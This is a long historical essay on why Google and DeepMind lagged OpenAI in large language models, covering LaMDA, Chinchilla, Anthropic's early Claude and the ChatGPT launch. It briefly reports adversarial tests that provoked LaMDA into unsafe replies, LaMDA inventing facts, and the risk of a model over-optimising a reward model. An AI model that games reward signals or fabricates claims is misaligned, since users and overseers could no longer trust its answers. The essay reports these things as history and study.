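Researchers at Google were using similar tests. When Tay arrived, people mostly judged transformers by how well they translated, how accurately they predicted text, or how much they improved after extra training on a single task. He recalls that learning from a few examples in a prompt became a research topic only with GPT-3. Researchers who were not measuring this ability could hardly notice that it was growing with scale.

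Godwin's second point was that large systems earned little credit for novelty. Conference reviewers often rejected papers on them as "just engineering", and he doubted that a lab that valued papers in elite journals would put major resources into a project with no clear route to *Nature* or *Science*. He noted that comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual academic background in machine learning. DeepMind's leaders seem to have looked down on this kind of work. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

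Brain had some of the same culture, partly because of how it recruited. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* explains that Google could offer academics an industry salary without the usual requirement to work on advertising or search ranking. People who joined for the freedom to choose their own topics would not have welcomed being told to spend a year cleaning data for someone else's model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, an early DeepMind researcher who later helped to lead Google's Gemini models, said in The Transcript Desk's interview that exploration, rather than team organisation, had been the key element ten years earlier.

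Godwin's third point was the risk to the organisation. In 2019 it was far from clear that reducing prediction error on internet text would produce anything remarkable, and a failure would have wasted a great deal of OpenAI's money and time. But OpenAI had something to prove, because many people saw it as a company without a clear focus. DeepMind had less to gain from taking the same risk, because it already had AlphaGo and Google's money let its scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue.

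DeepMind did take large gambles when it had a clear goal. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of the Go program that learned without human games, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Gwern points out that this is about half the 3,640 that GPT-3 took. If the estimate is right, DeepMind used that much compute on a board game more than two years before GPT-3. That fits Godwin's argument well, and it makes a shortage of chips an unlikely reason for DeepMind's delay.

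### What Hassabis believed about language

Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had scientific reasons for preferring games. In conversations with Mallaby after ChatGPT's release, he described two misjudgements about language.

The first was about the grounding problem, which is how a system that handles only symbols can connect them to things in the world. An AI program from the 1990s might store the fact that a dog has legs but be unable to find the legs in a picture. Hassabis used to ask himself how much a person would know from reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or how heavy the glass would feel. He concluded that an intelligent machine would have to act in the world, either through a robot body or inside a simulation such as a game. DeepMind's business plan had already listed the idea that "language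 is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes.

Hassabis now thinks that language is more grounded than he expected. He attributes this to the feedback models get from human testers, who have experienced the world directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 acquired its abilities in 2020 by predicting text, without any training on human feedback. The people who wrote that text had also experienced the world directly, and much of what they learned must have ended up in their writing.

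Hassabis's second misjudgement was to expect the internet to be far too small a sample of human behaviour. He told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier, he would have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ bits. The internet would then have covered almost none of it, and a model trained on the internet would have failed whenever someone asked for something new. He said the result could easily have been "pathetic". Instead, some 14 trillion words seem to be enough to capture most of what people do. Hassabis now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10¹³, though this is really a count of words, not a measurement of experience.

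Hassabis gave his explanation after the event, but he had no obvious reason to invent mistakes, and the business plan shows that his doubts about language were old. His doubts also fit what DeepMind built. They don't explain why DeepMind changed its mind later than OpenAI, whose leaders in 2017 also thought that self-play in games was the way to AGI. OpenAI was turning to language by the end of 2018, when it had a small GPT model of its own, while DeepMind did so only after GPT-3.

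Even people who followed language models closely could reasonably doubt that scaling would keep working. Gwern, who took scaling more seriously than most, wrote that results from several models, including Google's T5 and its chatbot Meena, had suggested to him that the gains were starting to shrink. He had expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and showed no such slowdown, but Google researchers could easily have drawn the same conclusion as Gwern from the earlier results.

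Disbelief in scale is a weaker explanation for Brain's later commitment. Dean had written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks with many processors, and he says that from 2011 he wanted Google to train much bigger ones. Shazeer was talking about a trillion parameters. Google would not have trained the models it did if nobody at Brain had believed in scale.

### Google's early large models

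By the number of parameters, Google was ahead of OpenAI for most of this period.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts network | January 2017 | up to 137 billion | Predicting text, translation |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Many language tasks, usually after further training on each |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | Translation from 100 languages into English |
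| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Filling in missing text, then further training on tasks |

Shazeer co-wrote the papers on all four, and the Switch Transformer reached the trillion parameters he had wanted, so he had not lacked chips.

But the parameter counts are misleading, because every model in the table except T5 used a mixture of experts. This design divides part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts makes the model larger without adding much arithmetic. The Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters but did only about a seventh as much arithmetic on a passage of text as the 11-billion-parameter T5. Training T5 took about a tenth as much compute as training GPT-3, by Brown and colleagues' figures. GPT-3 had fewer parameters than GShard, but it used all of them on every token.

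Google researchers trained the largest version of GShard on 2,048 TPU cores in four days. Training GPT-3 on the same cores would have taken about three months at 30% of their rated speed. A team at Google could evidently get a very large machine, but nobody there used one for three months to train a single language model.

Google's researchers had the chips, the software for spreading a model over thousands of them, and people who wanted to build larger models, but they had no single programme. They tested one design after another, each with its own paper and purpose. A good translation system gave nobody a reason to find out what a general text generator could do with a hundred times more compute. Shazeer said in 2026 that one unified team was much better than five small, fragmented ones.

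This conclusion supports the core of Luan's account, though not every detail. The marketplace was probably one cause of the scattered effort and partly a symptom of it, since managers could have taken the chips out of the market if they had wanted one big model. Brain's leaders eventually did something like that. In April 2022, almost two years after GPT-3, Google announced PaLM, which Dean helped to steer. It had 540 billion parameters and used all of them on every token.

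### DeepMind changes course

DeepMind moved sooner, training a language model called Gopher at the end of 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It did not announce the model until December 2021, so its publications made it look a year further behind than it was.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters. The Next Web described it as 60% larger than GPT-3 but only a little over a quarter the size of Google's trillion-parameter model, comparing total parameters rather than the number each model used at a time. DeepMind tested Gopher and a range of smaller versions, the smallest with tens of millions of parameters, on 152 tasks. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher's lead over older models was greatest in specialised subjects such as science and the humanities. Greater scale helped a lot with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language. It did little for logical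 reasoning or common sense, according to DeepMind passages quoted by Clark (2021) in *Import AI 277*.

The last finding gave some support to Hassabis's old doubts, but DeepMind was hopeful about the results as a whole. DeepMind researcher Jack Rae told reporters that language models were "not an area that has plateaued" (Slashdot, *DeepMind Tests the Limits of Large AI Language Systems With 280-Billion-Parameter Model*). In its announcement, DeepMind (2021) wrote that more powerful language models had "tremendous potential for building advanced AI", which was nearly the opposite of its business plan. It still presented the work as part of "a broader portfolio of AI research", so it had accepted that large language models mattered but was not yet putting them first.

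In March 2022 DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The study changed how labs planned their training runs. The researchers trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the combination of model size and amount of text that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute.

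DeepMind found that size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger with about 3.2 times as much text, not the 5.4 and 1.9 times that Kaplan and colleagues had advised. The compute for a training run is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepMind tested its conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

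| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%. It also needed only about a quarter of the arithmetic to generate each token, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

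OpenAI and DeepMind had therefore both made their largest models too big for the amount of text they used. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes operations = 120 × parameters². GPT-3's compute would then have been best used to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI was right that more compute would give a better model, but it followed poor advice on how to divide that compute between model size and text.

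DeepMind had made the same mistake even though it already had the necessary text. The collection it assembled for Gopher held about 2.3 trillion tokens, by Clark's figures, and it trained Gopher on only 13% as many. So DeepMind repeated OpenAI's error despite starting later. It was the first to find the error, perhaps because it valued careful measurement and was willing to train 400 small models to check a formula that others had accepted.

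DeepMind published papers on Gopher and Chinchilla but released neither model to the public.

### Brin's admission

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had returned to work on its AI, said at Stanford University in December 2025 that "we for sure messed up" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said Google had underinvested and had not taken the transformer seriously enough when it published the paper. He added that it "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute" and had been too scared to show people its chatbots because "chatbots say dumb things". He credited OpenAI with a "super smart insight" and noted that people from Google, such as Sutskever, had gone there to pursue it.

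Brin's admission carries some weight because people rarely have a motive to invent their own mistakes, though Google had recovered by then and he risked little by making it. Google had "underinvested" in the sense that it had not committed a large share of its compute to one language model. It had still spent heavily on compute overall. In the same talk, Brin said that Google had been developing its own AI chips for about 12 years and building huge data centres for even longer.

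Only senior people could have ordered that. The review of Mallaby's book describes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as "a bit myopic" about AI's potential around 2017. It adds that Google's founders, including Brin, understood the future of AI better but were not active enough in the company to compensate. Brin's remark about being scared concerns a separate decision to keep the chatbot LaMDA inside the company.

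## Chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept inside, 2020 to 2022

Meena, the chatbot that Brin said Google had been too scared to show people, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who wanted to build a program that imitated human conversation better than any before it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Much of it comes from former employees and unnamed people, so it is better evidence of what Google did than of why Google did it.

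### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (De Freitas Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) publicly described Meena in January 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. People chatted with it and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers needed the second question because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

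Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, and people averaged 86%. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* reported that Mitsuku, an older, prize-winning chatbot, scored 56%. Adiwardana and colleagues also compared several versions of Meena and found that the versions that predicted text better also conversed better. In the same month that OpenAI published its scaling law, Google therefore had evidence that better prediction would produce better chatbots.

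These scores did not measure whether Meena would insult anyone. The announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), said that Google was not offering a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, but might share the model itself with researchers in the coming months. The team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

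### LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and gave it far more data and compute. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 1,024 of its own chips for almost 58 days. Training took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than for GPT-3. Google had therefore done a GPT-3-sized training run for a single language model before PaLM, and then kept the model inside the company.

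De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people a month were using for tasks such as checking the weather. From 2020, the pair looked for ways to add LaMDA to Assistant, and the Assistant team experimented with using it to answer questions. De Freitas and Shazeer later asked Google to offer a public demonstration, but executives would not allow one.

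In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. LaMDA was not in any product, but 9to5Google reported that Google wanted to eventually use it in Assistant, Search and its office software.

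By then, De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated enough to plan their own company. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies that November. Its chatbot service, Character.AI, opened in 2022 and let people talk to imitations of figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had expected to have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

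Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested it. He said the company dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among the staff. Lemoine is the only named source for this account, which he gave after Google had fired him and which makes him central to the decision. Google did use the conference to introduce AI Test Kitchen, an app containing a restricted LaMDA. It opened the app to users in August, with structured scenarios instead of free conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Google may therefore have been deciding how much of LaMDA to show at the conference.

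### What Google's reviewers feared

In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had it praising Hitler, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. Some Google employees were already citing Tay as a warning while Google's own chatbot, Meena, was still secret.

Google's reviewers also had written rules to apply. In 2018 the company dropped a contract to identify drone targets for the US Department of Defense after employees protested, and Pichai announced seven AI principles. These included avoiding unfair bias and building and testing systems for safety. Google's May 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*, called compliance with these principles "the most important question". A model trained on internet text could hardly comply fully, because it learns the prejudices of the people who wrote that text.

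In late 2020 a dispute at Google over the risks of large language models became a public scandal. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher at the company, had co-written a paper on those risks, and Google wanted her to retract it. She said that Google fired her for refusing and for complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021, a week before Pichai showed LaMDA on stage, the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. If a Google chatbot had then caused harm, it would have looked as if the company had tried to suppress its own expert's warning.

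Lemoine's claim seemed to confirm one of those warnings. He worked in the group that tested LaMDA for hate speech, and came to believe it was a person. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how he submitted transcripts of nine conversations as evidence, including one in which the chatbot discussed its rights. Google rejected his argument and later fired him for publishing the conversations. Gebru and a co-author responded that his claim "shows we were right to be concerned" about machines that imitate consciousness, as ZDNet's *Sentient?* reported. Five months earlier, Google's own LaMDA researchers had also warned that users might attribute a personality to the system. Since it had convinced a trained tester, it might also convince members of the public.

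### How reliable LaMDA was

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured the quality, safety and factual grounding of the chatbot LaMDA. For quality, five raters judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply counted as having one of these traits only if at least three raters said it did.

For safety, the researchers used 1,458 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. They counted a reply as safe if, for each of Google's safety rules, at least two of three raters found no violation. For grounding, they took the replies that made claims about the outside world and calculated:

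groundedness = replies whose claims an authoritative source supports ÷ all replies that make such claims

They also asked paid raters to write their own replies using a search tool, and scored those replies the same way.

| Measure | Model before fine-tuning | LaMDA | LaMDA against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% | Close |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% | Close |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% | Better |
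| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% | Far behind |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% | Far behind |

The human replies were a low standard, as Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged, because the raters had little training and earned nothing extra for writing well. LaMDA's higher score for interestingness therefore means little, and its lower scores for safety and grounding are more worrying than they look.

LaMDA reached these scores by checking its replies before sending them. It drafted several, discarded any it rated likely to be unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. It could then send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support, and wrote instead that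 Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. But the checks could fail. LaMDA correctly told another user that Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, then wrote a few messages later that he had brought back rocks from it.

A safety score of 95.2% means that about 70 of the 1,458 replies were unsafe. If every reply had the same, independent chance of being unsafe, someone trying to provoke LaMDA would have had about an even chance of succeeding within 14 messages. *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022) notes that Google made the test especially difficult, so ordinary users would have seen fewer failures. Not every failure would have caused a scandal, because the rules also covered swearing. But Tay had shown that a public chatbot attracts people who want to make it misbehave.

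The grounding score was a bigger obstacle for Google, which promoted itself as a source of accurate answers. More than a quarter of LaMDA's replies that made factual claims had no reliable source behind them. Some of those claims may have been true, and a source can be wrong, so this is not quite an error rate. When LaMDA played Mount Everest for a lesson, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. When it recommended music, about 7% of its replies contained a broken link.

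On this evidence, LaMDA was not ready to answer factual questions under Google's name. It might well have been good enough for a game or an experiment with a clear warning, where an invented answer would have done less harm.

Scaling alone did little to make Google's LaMDA safer. Before fine-tuning, the 137-billion-parameter model scored only about three points higher on safety than the 2-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on examples that people had labelled, a set less than 0.001% the size of the pre-training data. Thoppilan and colleagues found these examples slow and expensive to collect, but expected more of them to bring further gains. They called LaMDA a recipe for eventually making versions fit for products.

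### Reliability against the other explanations

About a week after ChatGPT appeared, a Google employee asked at a company meeting whether it was "a missed opportunity" for Google, which had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar abilities, but that mistakes would hurt it more because people have to be able to trust its answers (Newsio, 2022). Dean also gave a reason beyond reliability, saying that the "reputational risk" made Google move "more conservatively than a small startup", as CNBC reported.

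Pichai put more weight on the model's problems when he spoke on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said that the LaMDA he had seen inside Google was "a lot more toxic" and that the company "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. He said Google also had a higher standard for releases because it was used to measuring the quality of search results.

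Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented Google's delay as a deliberate strategy. But Pichai said that Google was still working out how to release LaMDA, and that the value of such a product had not been entirely obvious.

The published scores support Pichai's claim that LaMDA was unreliable. That explains why Google kept a particular version of it inside, but not why LaMDA was still unreliable in November 2022 or why Google was in so little hurry to build a better version. By January 2022, Google's researchers had published a method that improved safety and grounding and had asked for more labelled data, and the company could have afforded a great deal of it.

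Fear for Google's reputation fits the pattern of refusals better. Google refused even a small test with outside researchers, which would have exposed few members of the public to harm and might have helped it find faults. The main risk of such a test was embarrassment, since a researcher could publish an ugly transcript. Nemade had already described this fear to TheWrap, and he told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Tay was a worry on the project. He was convinced that Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act. But he had stopped working on the chatbot before the later decisions.

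Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was at Google while it developed LaMDA, recalled that perhaps half of the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" of the model. They said it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine the search business. The other half saw it as the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. Suleyman left Google to start his own chatbot company and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, so he is not a neutral source. Still, he recalled people openly raising the threat to search.

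Google had reason to worry about that threat. Advertising on its search pages brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion revenue in 2022, and its search engine had 93% of the world market, according to Fortune (2023). Unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the report that Fox Business republished, that executives feared a public demonstration might hurt this business as well as Google's reputation. The executives may have feared that bad answers would make people trust search less, which is part of the concern about reputation. Aaron Levie raised a separate concern, that good answers would reduce clicks on Google's advertisements.

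There is little evidence that fear of losing clicks decided whether Google released LaMDA. That fear gave Google no reason to block a chatbot that played characters in video games, which would have taken no clicks from search. Google was also developing search products with generated answers, which staff had been demonstrating inside the company since early 2022, according to Elizabeth Reid, its vice-president of search. Concern for advertising may have made executives less eager to release LaMDA, but on this record it was not their main reason for keeping it inside.

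A better explanation for the slow pace is that Google had no product that needed a chatbot. It was already making money from language models by using them in Search to interpret queries and web pages, and Pichai credits them with some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. The early ideas for an open-ended chatbot were much smaller. Adiwardana and Luong suggested foreign-language practice and characters in interactive films, and Nemade's team thought of a bot that would phone people to rescue them from awkward situations.

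Google Assistant was an obvious product for LaMDA, but its hundreds of millions of users expected correct answers. Pichai thinks OpenAI had an advantage because it could see its models getting better at writing code through its work with the programming site GitHub. The improvements between models may have been more obvious in code than in conversation, and Google perhaps missed that signal.

Concern for its reputation therefore best explains why Google refused each request, and LaMDA's faults gave executives good reason for that concern. Because no product was urgent, nobody had to fix those faults by a particular date. Google later relaxed its standard. When it offered its chatbot Bard to testers in February 2023, it said there was now so much excitement that it wanted to release Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

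### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic had no search business or famous name to protect. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022. By the middle of the year it had a working model that it could have released publicly, but it used the model for safety research instead. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a few outside researchers got access that year.

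In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic had held Claude back because it could see how powerful the model was and worried that releasing it "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Google, by contrast, had held LaMDA back because it might perform badly in public. Amodei considered the race to have started once ChatGPT was out, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months.

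Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. This is hard to check, because nobody knows whether an unknown company's chatbot would have caught on in the summer of 2022, or whether Anthropic could have paid for enough chips to serve millions of people. Amodei also has an interest in describing the delay as a sacrifice. But his account of the motive fits what the company wrote much closer to the time. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the month it released Claude, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI progress to be slow enough to make the transition more manageable.

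The delay may not have prevented a race even while it lasted. In a 2023 forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The commenter offered no evidence and put the probability at about 30%. Another participant replied that OpenAI was still responsible for its decision to release ChatGPT, and that the wave of excitement would not have come so soon without that release.

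Part of the guess later gained support. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Altman then told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. These sources are anonymous and were speaking more than three years later. Claude may have hastened ChatGPT's release, but their account contradicts the stronger guess that it gave OpenAI the idea, because OpenAI employees were already working on chat assistants before the rumours arrived.

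If the sources are right, Anthropic gained less time by holding Claude back than Amodei suggests. OpenAI had considered launching its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought the launch forward by more than three months. A public release of Claude in mid-2022 would probably have started the race even earlier. But once Anthropic had built the model, just hearing about it gave a rival reason to hurry.

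## How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that it had finished training in early 2022, months before it heard rumours of Claude. Software developers had been able to use similar models for some time, but the general public had taken little notice. Further training, in which people rated the model's answers, turned it into something anyone could talk to.

### Training on human ratings

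GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. When researchers asked it for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced several more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 in three steps to follow instructions, with the help of about 40 hired contractors. They called the result InstructGPT.

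1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

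The reward model gives every answer a number. The gap between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A's score is two points higher. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, training a model too hard to raise its scores can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. In the third step, the researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score whenever GPT-3's answers differed too much from what it would have written after the first step.

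The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. By OpenAI's scaling law, a model that small should be far worse at predicting text, so the loss that OpenAI had used to plan GPT-3 poorly predicted what users would like. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

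The extra training for the largest model also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what went into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on this kind of training was at that time more useful than spending more on larger models.

However, people can prefer a wrong answer. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But on the TruthfulQA test, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. Even the largest version could accept a nonsensical premise. When a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

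Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the API's models. OpenAI's early release of GPT-3 had therefore made its next product easier to build. Google had no outside users for LaMDA until August 2022, so it had no comparable record of what people wanted from a model.

### A prototype that few people loved

ChatGPT applied the same method to conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies (OpenAI, 2022). In interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Liam Fedus, a researcher who helped build ChatGPT, said that the conversational data had made a big difference. But John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder whose team developed it, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier models on standard tests.

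Accounts differ on how the project began. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* starts with WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that a team began work in early 2022 because conversation would supply the constant feedback needed for training. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, traces the project to a hackathon. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of one of his interviews, OpenAI wanted to hear directly from consumers because changes to its models kept breaking the apps developers had built on them. The accounts may describe different groups that joined the same project.

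Schulman told Manke, an interviewer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the 30 or 40 friends and family members who first tested the chatbot basically liked it, but that nobody raved about it. The Verge reported that there were about 50 testers, and Fedus thought about 10% of them used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026, Brockman described a group of about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay.

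Fedus and Brockman drew different lessons from what were probably separate tests. Fedus told Heaven that the private trial had given the team confidence. Brockman said only someone close to the details could have seen signs of demand.

Many testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI tried building specialised assistants for tasks such as meetings and coding. It lacked the data to train expert bots, and testers kept trying to use each prototype for other things. Schulman argued for a general chatbot. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved the general version in autumn 2022 and revived it in November, after the specialised ones had failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman described the release to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

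Staff had good reasons for doubt. Fedus told The Verge that the model "couldn't even do arithmetic", and it made things up. Shortly before the launch, Sutskever asked it ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025) that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. By then staff were also used to GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Brockman said whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one.

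### The argument for trying it

Some weeks before the launch, OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release the chatbot. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that people were unsure whether it was the right thing to do or worth their time, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. OpenAI had few GPUs to spare for a free chatbot, and it saw itself as a company that made tools for developers and businesses.

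The developer business was still small. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million. Altman said in a 2025 Stratechery interview that copywriting was the only field in which customers had built real businesses on GPT-3.

Altman had noticed that developers who visited the Playground liked to chat with the model. Lightcap remembered that Altman strongly supported "just trying it" because he thought there was something personal about exchanging text with a model. Altman's own explanation was that young people mostly text.

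OpenAI had originally planned to wait and launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Many staff feared that nobody would care about one using the older GPT-3.5. But Altman wanted to introduce a good chat interface first, because he worried that getting it and GPT-4 at the same time would shock people too much. Brockman also wanted to launch early, to test OpenAI's servers on real traffic before the GPT-4 launch.

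Neither of them mentioned a rival in these interviews, but other reports do. The Verge cites a New York Times report that some team members feared competitors would launch first. Forbes connects the project's revival with the excitement over Stable Diffusion, an image generator from another company. Reuters' anonymous sources dated the rumours of Claude to mid-November, which fits The Verge's chronology, in which Schulman chose the launch date with two weeks left in November.

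Executives have little reason to credit a rival for their greatest success, so their silence is weak evidence against the reports. But a rival can explain only why OpenAI rushed the launch, since the company already had a working chatbot. Altman also wanted the product out before the holidays. Kahn suggested that OpenAI might have timed the launch to help it raise money, but the company denied this.

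Participants also disagree about who made the decision and when.

| Participant | Source | What they remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap, 2023 | OODA Loop | Executives debated the release for a whole meeting, and Altman was strongly in favour |
| Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, 2024 | The Verge | Schulman had the deciding vote and pushed for an early release alongside Altman |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Stratechery | Most people were against it, and Altman finally said "Let's do it" |
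| Mark Chen, 2025 | OpenAI Podcast | The decision was still open the night before |

The accounts can all be true if Altman approved the launch, Schulman set the date and others could still have called it off. Altman credits himself in his account. Fedus and Kim had less to gain by crediting Schulman, who had left for Anthropic by the time they spoke, so their memory of his role deserves some weight. Lightcap's account, given closer to the event, supports the claim that Altman argued for the release.

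The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and prepared the launch in about two weeks, or ten days according to *Inside ChatGPT* on Lenny's Podcast. To save time, it left out chat history, which became the first feature users requested. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### What "research preview" meant

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, made it free and asked users to report its mistakes. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that it might fail to answer a question until the user rephrased it. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that the label meant OpenAI guaranteed nothing, not even that the service would stay up.

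People expected less of a playful, experimental chatbot than of a search engine, and tolerated more mistakes from it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in 2023 that a single factual mistake had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people relied on their products for search.

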